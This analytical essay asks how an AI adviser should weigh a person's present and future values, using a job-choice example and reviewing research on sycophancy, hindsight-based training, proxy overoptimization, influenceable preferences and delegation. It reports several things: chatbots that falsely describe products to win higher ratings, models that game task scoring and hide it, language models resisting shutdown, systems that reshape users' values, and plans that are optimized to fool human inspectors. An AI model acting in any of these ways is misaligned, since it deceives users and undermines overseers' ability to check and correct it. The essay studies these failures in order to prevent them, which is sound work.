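|---|---|---|---|
| It may well move | A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| It is staying | B | 0.60 | 0.475 |

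The false assurance raises the adviser's rating but leaves Ana 0.075 worse off. If users rate advice by how good their prospects look, training on those ratings will push the system towards answers that make prospects look good, even if nobody intends this.

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to show raters the outcome of the advice before they rate it. Since nobody can wait years for each training example, a language model simulates what the user would do and how it would turn out. The simulation can still help if it contains errors, as long as it doesn't depend on the adviser's claims. An error about office moves, for example, would be the same whatever the adviser said about them, so the adviser gains nothing by lying.

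The rater also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose each period's value lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the period before. Liang and colleagues show that $N$ periods of hindsight give the difference in value between two ways of advising to within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}.$$

This error shrinks quickly for a shopper, who learns nearly everything about a purchase when it arrives. If Ana gives each year 95 per cent of the weight of the year before, the bound after ten years is still 57 per cent of the largest possible difference.

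### Shopping, restaurant and course advice

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advise people about products, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the customer chooses among three options and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Each option has a price and eight features, each of which is present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot can see all of this information, but the customer has to ask for it.

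The researchers could therefore calculate how well each customer did. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys something that fails the requirement gets −1. Otherwise the utility is the price of the cheapest option that meets the requirement, divided by the price the customer paid. For example, a customer who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable model is $400 gets 0.8.

The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small Meta models from 2023 and 2024. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and simulated the outcomes. For each kind of advice, it also compared pairs of conversations and picked the one with better service, which produced 10,000 comparisons for training. In one version it chose right after the conversations, and in another, called "partial hindsight", it chose after being shown whether the item the customer had bought met the requirement.

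The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO trains the adviser against a reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the recorded comparisons.

| When the simulated customer judged | Method | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
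| Straight after the conversation | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| After a simulated outcome | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that failed their one requirement, which was worse for them than buying nothing. In one conversation, a customer needed a television that could play 3D films. The cheapest set's description didn't mention 3D, but the chatbot said all three sets could play 3D films, and the customer bought the cheapest.

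With restaurant and course advice, immediate ratings also rose while utility fell, and hindsight helped there too. It helped even when the small adviser model simulated the outcomes itself, although shopping utility under PPO was then 0.12 instead of 0.18.

Liang and colleagues also ran a study in which 200 people each went through one shopping scenario with one of two Llama-3-8B advisers. Participants picked questions from a short menu, read pre-generated replies, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

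| What the adviser learned from | Rating before the outcome | Rating after | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Judgements after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, the two advisers looked equally good. For the adviser trained on immediate judgements, the researchers found no significant correlation between people's first ratings and how well those people did, so the ratings were nearly useless for judging its advice.

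This is strong evidence that the effect can occur, but weaker evidence of its size in current products. The models were small and are now old, and simulated customers supplied all the training judgements. The simulated customer agreed with the majority of 30 real people in every scenario, but only ten scenarios were tested. A company that also penalised false statements would presumably see a smaller gap, since most of the damage came from chatbots misdescribing the goods.

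Even in hindsight, people also can't compare their choice with alternatives they never saw, as one of the paper's examples shows. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The adviser trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain, although the utility was only 0.81. Ana will have the same problem because she can't see how the jobs she turns down would have gone.

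The study also assigned each participant a requirement, such as 8K, so it was always clear what counted as success. Outcomes could correct participants' beliefs about the products, but participants never had to find out whether they really wanted what they were assigned.

### Following advice without feeling better

The best evidence on personal advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 UK residents. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem of their choice with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers surveyed participants before the conversation, straight after it, and again two to three weeks later, when about 95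 per cent took part.

At the follow-up, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. The figure was 77.7 per cent when the model had a participant's personal details and 73.6 per cent when it didn't. People were somewhat less willing to act on career advice (64.8 per cent) than on health advice (73.0 per cent). They weren't noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher, and more than 60 per cent followed advice that an automated grader had put in the higher-stakes bands.

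The researchers measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on the combined scale than people who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so there was no sign of a lasting gain. People who had followed the advice felt better than people who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps acting on a suggestion is good for people whatever it concerns, or perhaps people already ready to change something were more likely both to act and to feel better.

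A developer who counted followed advice as a success would have rated this system highly, while one who measured mood at the end of the chat would have limited it to discussing hobbies. Neither measure would have predicted that the two groups would feel about the same at the follow-up.

The trial is good evidence about one short conversation, because the researchers assigned people at random and nearly all of them came back. Given its results, such a conversation is unlikely to produce a large average gain in well-being within three weeks compared with a chat about hobbies. The trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because every group talked to one, and even the hobby group received suggestions. It also provides little evidence about daily use over months, when habits and trust might build up, or about people in crisis, whom it wasn't designed to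 study. An extra filter blocked potentially harmful replies, and the researchers relied on participants' own reports of what they had done.

Three weeks is especially short for a decision like Ana's, because someone who took the advice to retrain as a nurse would still be applying for courses. Well-being is also only part of what Ana cares about. If she chose C for the sake of meaningful work, she might sleep worse for a year and still think she had made the right choice.

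### Flattery and good ratings

Users may also give high ratings to an adviser that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much. They found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants.

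In one of two experiments detailed in the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system over eight rounds. The researchers set the system either to endorse the user's actions or not to. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the endorsing version judged themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9 per cent better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

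The endorsing version mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain this. An adviser could do the same to Ana by praising her loyalty to her parents without ever asking whether her father wants her to turn down C for his sake.

Users can't easily correct for this. In Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants judged the flattering and unflattering systems equally objective. The flattery often came in neutral, academic language. For example, when a user asked about having spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, a model called the behaviour unconventional and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

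The experiments measured people's intentions straight after the chat, so they don't show who later regretted not apologising. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, since nobody heard the other side of their conflicts. But the ratings are still an unreliable guide to what people value later, because the same person would have come away with a different view of the conflict after talking to the other version of the AI, and would probably have rated whichever version agreed with them higher.

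Ratings also depend on what the user wanted beforehand. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather tell an AI system or a human stranger about an emotional experience, then assigned them a partner at random for a five-minute chat. The AI got better ratings than the strangers only from people who had preferred an AI, although an automated judge found no difference in empathy between its messages to them and its messages to everyone else.

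### A month of talking to ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues also looked at whether the conversation changed whom people would choose to talk to. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. The paper's participant counts imply that about 68 per cent of the AI group and about 62 per cent of the stranger group had wanted an AI to begin with. So most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found it better than they had feared, rather than from people won over by five minutes with an AI.

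A longer trial, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, gives clearer evidence that AI use shifts preferences. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned personal topics to some and impersonal topics to others, and let the rest talk about anything. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to do so with a human, and they could say yes to both.

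| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: start | End | Would choose a human: start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The group that kept to impersonal topics hardly changed, so the shift probably came from what people talked about and not just from using a chatbot every day. The groups started from different levels, but the difference remained when the researchers controlled for this. However, in the group that could discuss anything, the fall in choosing a human wasn't significantly larger than in the impersonal group. The results cover fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, after exclusions for missed sessions and incomplete surveys. The researchers measured stated preferences and didn't track whether participants actually phoned their friends less.

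Even if the participants did change, the change wasn't obviously bad for them. Some may simply have learned from experience that a chatbot was a better listener than they had assumed. Others may have been losing a habit they would have wanted to keep. Both groups could give ChatGPT the same high rating on day 28, after they had already changed.

### When the adviser changes the judge

Work such as hospice care can change what Ana values, but an adviser adds a problem because it can steer her towards a particular change. Suppose again that job A would make her care mostly about money, while job B would leave her values as they are. The scores in this invented example are for one year in each job.

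| | A year at A | A year at B |
|---|---|---|
| Present Ana | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ana after a year at A | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Ana prefers B now, but after a year at A she would prefer A. The adviser is planning her next two years, and its recommendation depends on whether it adds up the scores she gives now or the ones she would give later.

| Whose scores count | Two years at A | Two years at B | Recommendation |
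|---|---|---|---|
| Present Ana's, for both years | 0.8 | 1.2 | B |
| Each year's Ana, for that year | 1.3 | 1.2 | A |
| The Ana at the end, for both years | 1.8 | 1.2 | A |

The comparison assumes that both Anas use the same scale. A hindsight rating corresponds to the bottom row. It protects Ana from false hopes, but here it rewards the adviser for changing what she values. Liang and colleagues' definitions don't cover this case because they hold her values, $\theta$, fixed.

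Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model in which $\theta$ can change. At each step, the system's action can change both the state of the world and $\theta$, which includes the person's beliefs and moods as well as their preferences. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every $\theta$ the person could come to have. Ana's problem is ambiguous in this sense, so more data about either Ana won't settle it.

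They compare eight possible objectives for a system, including the three in the table, and argue that ordinary training already resembles some of them. A recommender system that maximizes clicks over time counts each click by how the user values it at that moment, like the middle row. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to the bottom row, because people compare answers after reading them. A system can then do well by winning the reader over, including by flattery or leaving things out.

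Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently rates being converted at −100, but once converted, he would rate every further conspiracy video at +100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's ratings at that moment, it will convert him as long as it plans at least three steps ahead. The researchers also prove that a system scoring this way will always bring about a change like this that can't be undone, if it plans far enough ahead and the person's long-run average rating after the change is higher than any they could reach without it.

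This complicates asking for what is best in the long run. Suppose Ana took five years at A to acquire the new values. Over those years she would be 1.0 worse off in total than at B, but she would then be 0.3 better off each year, so A would pull ahead in the ninth year. An adviser that planned for five years would recommend B, and one that planned for twenty would recommend A. Short planning isn't safe either. A system that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose.

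Counting only present Ana's scores gives the answer she would want today, but it would also hold her to today's values if she later changed her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a client approves of at the start of treatment and keeps encouraging the unhealthy thinking the client endorsed then. Counting only present scores also doesn't guarantee that the person stays the same. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original wish would make him a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he became.

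The remaining objectives also have problems. The system could rely on one version of the person, such as the idealized Ana of the second view, but somebody has to choose which one. It could instead use the values Ana would have developed without it, or avoid changing how her values develop at all. Carroll and colleagues found that such restrictions either still allowed harmful influence or ruled out almost everything the system could do.

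They also point out that the same numbers can describe good or bad influence. If A were hospice work instead of a well-paid office job, present Ana might still give it 0.4 and later Ana 0.9, but many people would then say that the adviser had helped her grow. To defend judging the two cases differently, they would have to appeal to something outside the table, such as whether she knew about the change in advance and agreed to it. An adviser could at least tell her that people who take A tend to end up caring more about money, and ask whether she wants that to happen to her.

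Their own proposal allows influence only if it is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that none of the person's possible selves would judge the result worse than if the system had done nothing. Suppose Ana would take B without any advice. Steering her to A fails the test, because present Ana scores A at 0.8 and B at 1.2. Helping her negotiate a better salary at B passes, since both Anas would welcome the money. But if she would have taken A unaided, the test forbids steering her to B, because the Ana whom A would have produced scores B at 0.6 and A at 1.8. So the rule favors whatever would have happened without the system, even if present Ana would be dismayed by it.

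The test also requires knowing what would have happened without the system. In the month-long trial, the people who kept to impersonal topics provided a rough idea of this. If Ana has talked to the same adviser every day for years, she has no such comparison group, so neither she nor the adviser can say with much confidence what she would have been like without it.

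## What happens when a stated standard is optimized, and how much to hand over

Whichever view Ana takes, her AI system has to act on some standard, such as a weighted sum, a forecast of what she would conclude on reflection, a rubric or a rule for drawing up shortlists. A rough standard is often good enough for comparing three job offers. It may do badly when the system searches thousands of vacancies or designs a plan for her whole life, because a larger search also turns up more options that the standard rates too highly.

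Suppose the system's score for a job is the job's real value to Ana plus an error, and that the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution across jobs with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring job of three scores about 1.2 above the mean, and the top-scoring job of 10,000 scores about 5.4 above it. In both cases, half of the expected excess is real value and half is error. The longer search is worthwhile because it finds her a much better job, though she may be disappointed because the score also overrates that job by much more.

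The search can leave her worse off if a few of the errors are far larger than any real difference between jobs. Suppose one advert in 1,000 is a fake that matches her criteria perfectly. The chance of finding a fake is 0.3 per cent among three adverts but close to 100 per cent among 10,000, and the system will pick a fake if there is one.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term overoptimization for cases where a system's results score well on the stated objective but badly on the real one. This also happens without AI, as when universities reward good grades in the hope that students will learn and get organised cheating. He expects the gap between the two objectives to do more harm as systems become more capable, partly because people will trust them with more important decisions and partly because the systems will be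 better at exploiting the gap.

### A life with meaning left out

The worst mistake in a standard may be an omission. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this case with a simple model. The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each good the person cares about, and her utility rises with each. Limited resources prevent her from having a lot of everything, and each good has a lowest possible level. The system is given a proxy that covers only some of the goods, and it changes the world gradually, by any route, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

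If this process converges, every good missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could give up a little of it, spend the freed resources on a good the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further.

That needn't be a disaster, since the missing good may matter little. Their main theorem uses two conditions to identify when it is.

- For any level of utility, the states that are affordable and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, anyone who goes far enough in any direction reaches a life that is either unaffordable or worse than that level.
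- At least one missing good can fall low enough.

For any level of utility, however terrible, maximizing the proxy will eventually bring the person down to that level or lower if the first condition holds and a good missing from the proxy can fall far enough. This is true for every proxy that leaves something out and every method of optimizing it. The theorem's converse also holds, so if the first condition fails, some incomplete proxy does not lead to this result.

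In an invented example, Ana asks an AI system to design her life from scratch. She lists pay, free time and closeness to family, but leaves out meaning because it is hard to score. On a new scale, having a good at level $x$ uses $2^x$ units of her time, money and energy, so each extra point takes twice as much as the one before. She has 64 units, and her true utility is the sum of all four levels. In her present life, pay and free time are at 3, family is at 4 and meaning is at 5, which uses all 64 units (8 + 8 + 16 + 32). The system moves resources out of meaning and divides what it has equally among the other three goods.

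| Level of meaning | Sum of the three listed goods | Sum of all four goods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (her present life) | 10.00 | 15.00 |
| 4 | 12.00 | 16.00 |
| 2 | 12.97 | 14.97 |
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| −10 | 13.25 | 3.25 |

At first the system helps Ana, and it reaches the best life available to her, at 16. But its score is still rising at that point, so it keeps going. A meaning level below zero might represent work she believes harms people. Moving meaning from 0 to −10 raises the system's score by 0.07 and leaves Ana worse off by 9.93.

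With the three job offers, leaving out meaning would have done little damage, because nobody had designed the offers to have as little of it as possible. A and B tie when scored on pay, free time and family alone, and picking A would leave her 0.05 worse off if all four goods matter equally.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises two objections to the theorem. First, it predicts ruin only when a missing good can fall very low. If no job can be worse than meaningless, Ana's score falls no lower than 13.18, and someone whose present life scored 12 would be better off after the optimization. Second, a utility function with a limit on how bad things can get always fails the theorem's first condition, although a proxy can do harm in such a world.

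Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some good missing from the proxy is above its minimum now, and that any possible life with that good at its minimum would be worse than the present one. When both hold, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Ana's case meets this condition even if meaning can't go below 0, because she scores 15 now and no possible life without meaning scores above 13.18. She could also check this without mathematics, by asking whether any realistic amount of money, leisure and family life would make up for work that meant nothing to her.

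Both results describe where optimization ends but not how soon the harm starts, so a system that improves Ana's life a little and then stops may never reach the harmful part of the table. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), also had doubts about how far the results apply to real settings.

A standard can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give a small reward to something useful only as a means. Say Ana saves money so that she can take a year off to write, and the year is worth 100 points to her. In the model, a long ordinary stretch follows reaching the goal, here 100 periods worth nothing, so pursuing the year off earns about 1 point per period. If the proxy also gives 5 points for each period in which she has savings, the highest-scoring plan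 is to keep the savings and never take the year. The mistake looks harmless because savings really are good for Ana, and she would say so if an interviewer asked.

### Plans made to pass inspection

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* that Ana won't be able to catch these faults by inspecting the finished plan if the search that produced it was extensive enough. He had Christiano's formal version of ideal reflection partly in mind.

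Armstrong begins with a malicious AI that can only propose future worlds for people to approve. It would design a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering where no inspector will look. Such a design should be possible because a world is far more complicated than anyone's way of inspecting it. Armstrong then argues that the problem doesn't require a malicious AI. If siren worlds are possible, a search through all the options will come across them.

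Most of the trouble would come from what he calls marketing worlds, which hide no deliberate evil but rank highest at impressing the inspector. A truly good world is unlikely to rank as high, because its people have more important things to do than look happy for an observer. In a comment, he imagines two superintelligences competing for a high score on a scale they both know. One looks after independent, happy people, and the other, which controls puppets that can appear to feel anything, will probably score higher.

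Extra checks don't remove the problem. If Ana adds an automatic filter and then a closer look, the search finds whatever passes both. If she is choosing a job, this could be a job description that answers each of her doubts as it occurs to her.

One commenter pointed out that nobody can search through possible universes, but Armstrong was also worried about a more realistic case, in which an AI simulates the results of its own plan and a person glances at them before approving it. The argument depends on faking a good result being easier than delivering one. When Ana can check something exactly, such as whether her salary has arrived, the easiest way to pass the check is usually to pay her. Faking is a greater risk with meaning, because her only test for it is how the work sounds to her.

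### Training against rewards and rubrics

Training is also a search, through ways of behaving. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained systems against a simplified reward model and, as Neth notes, found a pattern much like the one in Ana's table. The learned score kept rising while true quality rose and then fell. Neth counts flattery and deception in chatbots as later examples of the same failure, because users' approval is the proxy. The shopping advisers trained on immediate ratings fit this description. Neth also cites work from 2025 in which language models exploited the scoring of coding and problem-solving tasks and concealed it.

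Rubrics replace one opaque score with many visible ones, but someone or something still has to apply them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, point out that a mistake in applying a rubric does more damage in training than in testing. In testing, the mistake adds noise to the scores of a fixed set of answers, whereas a system rewarded for it in training learns to produce more answers that trigger it.

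They trained a judge model that gave the right verdict on 95.0 per cent of criteria in a held-out test. If its errors were independent, it would still get at least one verdict wrong 40 per cent of the time when applying a rubric with ten criteria. Those errors might average out across a thousand answers, but not if training keeps producing the kind of answers the judge gets wrong.

Yu and colleagues work on questions about images, and they try to leave as little as possible to the judge's discretion.

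- When a criterion has an exact answer, such as a time on a clock, a language model only copies the value out of the response, and an ordinary program checks it. The model never sees the right answer, so it can't copy that by accident.
- For other criteria, the judge sees the text but not the image. Otherwise it might work out the answer itself and give credit for something the response never stated.
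- Some criteria are essential. If a response fails one of them, or only partly meets two, its whole score becomes 0, however well it does on the rest.

If Ana's rubric made it essential to explain what a recommendation depends on, the adviser who promised her no regrets would score 0 instead of 0.50.

Compared with training on the final answer alone, their method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2 across three sets of training data. In their audits, the program checks and the hidden information also reduced the number of bad answers that passed. The gains are small and come from tasks where most questions have a right answer.

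The set-up of the experiment is informative too. Yu and colleagues saved each model every 100 steps over 1,000 steps of training and reported the best version, because late in training the models began to overfit, meaning that they got better at the training questions at the expense of new ones. The problem was worse for the models trained on final answers alone. So even a correct answer key can be optimized for too long. (They picked the best version using the same benchmarks they report, which probably flatters both methods.)

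A rubric is also an incomplete proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. Accurate judging can enforce the rubric's criteria, but any quality the rubric omits can still get worse.

### Reading the standard as evidence

One remedy is for the system to doubt the function it receives. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her function doesn't penalize it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava. A better robot would infer that Alice wrote the function for places without lava, where penalizing lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour, so the missing penalty isn't evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

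The formal version assumes that designers tend to write functions that work well in the setting they have in mind. Let $w$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the weights the designer wrote, and $\tilde M$ the setting. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^\top \phi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\,]\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of what the system ends up doing when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing functions. The system reverses this with Bayes' rule to find out which true weights are plausible.

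None of Ana's three offers involved night shifts. Suppose that, before seeing her weights, the system considers it equally likely that she doesn't mind nights or that they reduce a job's value to her by 0.5. What she wrote fits both possibilities equally well, so they remain equally likely. The system then finds a night job that scores 0.75 on her four goods, compared with 0.57 for B under her interview weights. Taken literally, her function ranks the night job first. Once the system allows for what she may have left out, the night job is worth either 0.75 or 0.25, which averages 0.50, so B ranks first. Asking her about nights would raise the expected value of her choice from 0.57 to 0.66. That gain of 0.09 is nine times the gain from the earlier question about her exact weights.

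Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated world with four kinds of terrain. They report that it did substantially better than taking the function literally. In two of the four versions of the test, the designer provided no label for lava, and the robot had to recognise unfamiliar ground from raw sensor data.

The method has three limitations. Computing the probabilities exactly is impractical, so the method approximates them. It also keeps only the part of the stated function that affects behaviour in the original setting, although Ana probably meant her weights to be some guide to jobs she hadn't seen. Finally, the candidate functions have to include the right possibilities. If none of them penalizes night work, the system will recommend the night job with complete confidence.

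### Caution and its price

A system that is uncertain about its objective still has to decide how to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the unfavourable possibilities, which would put the night job at 0.25. This protects Ana from disasters but biases the system against anything new. If her three offers are all in one city, it may never mention a job abroad.

Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about people shouldn't have a strict utility function, and that their objective should sometimes treat the ranking of two outcomes as uncertain. He was writing about conflicts between moral principles, but one of his proofs applies directly to Ana's cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To break the cycle, at least two of the three comparisons have to become uncertain. If only the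 last one did, A would still definitely beat B and B would definitely beat C, so A would have to beat C, and the last comparison wouldn't be uncertain.

Eckersley lists several options for a system that has no certain ranking, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching harder for a clearly better option. He calls none of them ideal. If the system did nothing, Ana would lose all three jobs when the offers expire. Searching harder might find an offer that ranks first under every reasonable set of weights, but a longer search also turns up more fakes.

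Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could hold every good outside the proxy at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, or the person could keep changing the proxy. Under suitable assumptions, combining the two leads to the best possible state. At each step, the system trades between the good that currently adds most to utility for the resources it uses and the good that adds least, and holds all the others fixed.

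In Ana's present life, pay is at level 3 and meaning is at level 5. The first trade would bring both to 4.32 and raise her total from 15 to 15.64. Further trades would bring every good to 4 and her total to 16.

Neth objects that this requires measuring every good and how much each one matters, when people use proxies because they can't do that. Ana left meaning out because she couldn't score it. Neth's more modest suggestion is to optimize the best available proxy and stop when things get worse. Ana would then only need to notice whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard. The damage may take years to appear, and if she is less happy after six months, that may be because of the plan or because her father is getting worse.

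### Accepting good enough

Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" means taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Armstrong recommends something similar, in which the system picks at random from the options people would judge acceptable. Marketing worlds are then unlikely to come up, because they are rare even among acceptable options and are favored only when the system picks the highest-scoring option.

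For example, suppose again that one advert in 1,000 is a fake with a perfect score, and that 50 in 1,000 are for jobs that would really suit Ana.

| Adverts searched | Chance of at least one suitable job | Chance of at least one fake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A system that picks the highest-scoring advert will pick a fake whenever there is one. Taking the first acceptable advert instead results in a fake only one time in 51, and means looking at about 20 adverts on average. Stopping a highest-score search after 50 adverts is nearly as safe and gives her some choice between suitable jobs.

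The drawback is that Ana gets an ordinary suitable job when a longer search might have found an excellent one. If she sets her standard for "acceptable" so high that only one real job in 10,000 passes, fakes outnumber real jobs ten to one among the adverts that pass, and her satisficing system does about as badly as a maximizing one. The calculation also assumes that fakes stay rare. Armstrong warns that a limited search is safe only if nothing among the options is itself optimizing for the inspector's criteria. Employers who use AI to write adverts that pass applicants' filters would violate this condition.

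A system told to accept anything above a level can still maximize, since the maximum is also above that level. Aspiration-based designs therefore give the system a target to hit on average, such as saving €20,000 over five years. A crude planner could do this recklessly by tossing a coin between the most aggressive plan, which would save €60,000 on average, and the most wasteful, which would lose €20,000. Better designs choose a moderate action at each step and adjust the target for the next. They provably meet the original target on average if it is achievable and the system's predictions are correct. This removes the pressure towards extremes in savings, but it doesn't protect goods that have no target.

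Armstrong also suggests searching only through decisions that people already consider important. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions produce about 33 million possible futures, and he thought a set that small was unlikely to contain a marketing world. Ana could restrict the system to real vacancies at employers she can visit, which would let her check every option but exclude any job outside that range.

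### From search to action

Economists call the underlying problem the principal-agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can only partly observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes how close this is to specifying rewards for AI. In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield made a more specific comparison, to incomplete contracts. No employment contract covers every situation, because its drafters make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking of everything would take too much effort. A human employee fills the gaps from custom, common sense and the knowledge that a court may enforce terms nobody wrote down. Nothing comparable fills the gaps in Ana's weighted sum. The parties to a contract can also leave a matter open and settle it when it arises, as Ana does whenever she keeps a decision for herself.

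The least she can delegate is the search. The system gathers vacancies, removes those that break her firm rules and reports the facts about the rest, and she picks. The function doesn't need weights for this, because it only has to identify clear failures, such as a salary that doesn't cover the rent. A wrong rule can still remove a good job, so she should see which rules removed the most vacancies. This arrangement stops working when 400 vacancies remain, because she can't read them all, and the order in which the system lists them then acts as a ranking.

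A shortlist of five needs a better function, one that is unlikely to leave out an excellent job, although it doesn't have to rank the five correctly. It can ignore goods that hardly vary among the vacancies, but it has to include meaning. The system can use the several sets of weights from the fourth view to choose jobs that do well under different sets, rather than five that do well under the same one. It could also add one or two jobs at random from the rest, which would give Ana a chance to notice something her function had missed. She can't tell from the list which jobs are missing, and when the system selects from 10,000 vacancies, the five may all be jobs whose adverts make them score too high.

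If the system acts unless Ana objects, its first choice has to be acceptable nearly every time, or she has to be able to see its faults in time to stop it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, regular supervision guarantees improvement only if the system changes things slowly compared with how often the person steps in, and doesn't waste resources. If she knows only that the system will raise the proxy, the only way to guarantee that she loses nothing is to switch it off immediately. A veto also requires a system that lets her stop it. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it isn't clear how much of that is role-play.

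People are poor at using vetoes, too. Eckersley worries about users being too slow to question decision-support tools. In the British trial of personal advice, most people said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions, even when the stakes were higher. If Ana never uses her veto, the system is in effect acting alone, so it would be safer for it to wait for her approval, at least for a decision about a job.

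To act alone, the system needs either a function that covers everything Ana cares about in that area, including how she feels about risk, or decisions so minor that gaps in the function don't matter. More experience won't necessarily close those gaps. Hadfield-Menell studied a robot that learns from a person's orders and may disobey them when it estimates that another action would serve the person better. It must sometimes disobey to do better than the person would alone. But if its model omits something the person cares about, it can go on making mistakes indefinitely, however many orders it receives.

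How much to hand over also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether Ana could undo it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the system would pick the wrong job, and that she would lose 0.2 for every year she stayed in it. If she had to stay ten years, the expected loss would be 0.40. With a three-month trial period, a wrong choice would lose her 0.05 before she left and perhaps another 0.10 while she found something else, so the expected loss would be 0.03. If consulting her properly means a loss of 0.05 in time and worry, the system should consult her in the first case and could reasonably go ahead in the second. For an aeroplane seat, the trouble of asking every time would outweigh the benefit.

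This calculation counts a decision as reversible if Ana could undo it, but she would also have to want to. She could resign from A at any time, but if the job has by then made her care mostly about money, the option of leaving no longer protects the things she cares about now. The system shouldn't treat a job like that as a low-risk experiment just because she can give notice.
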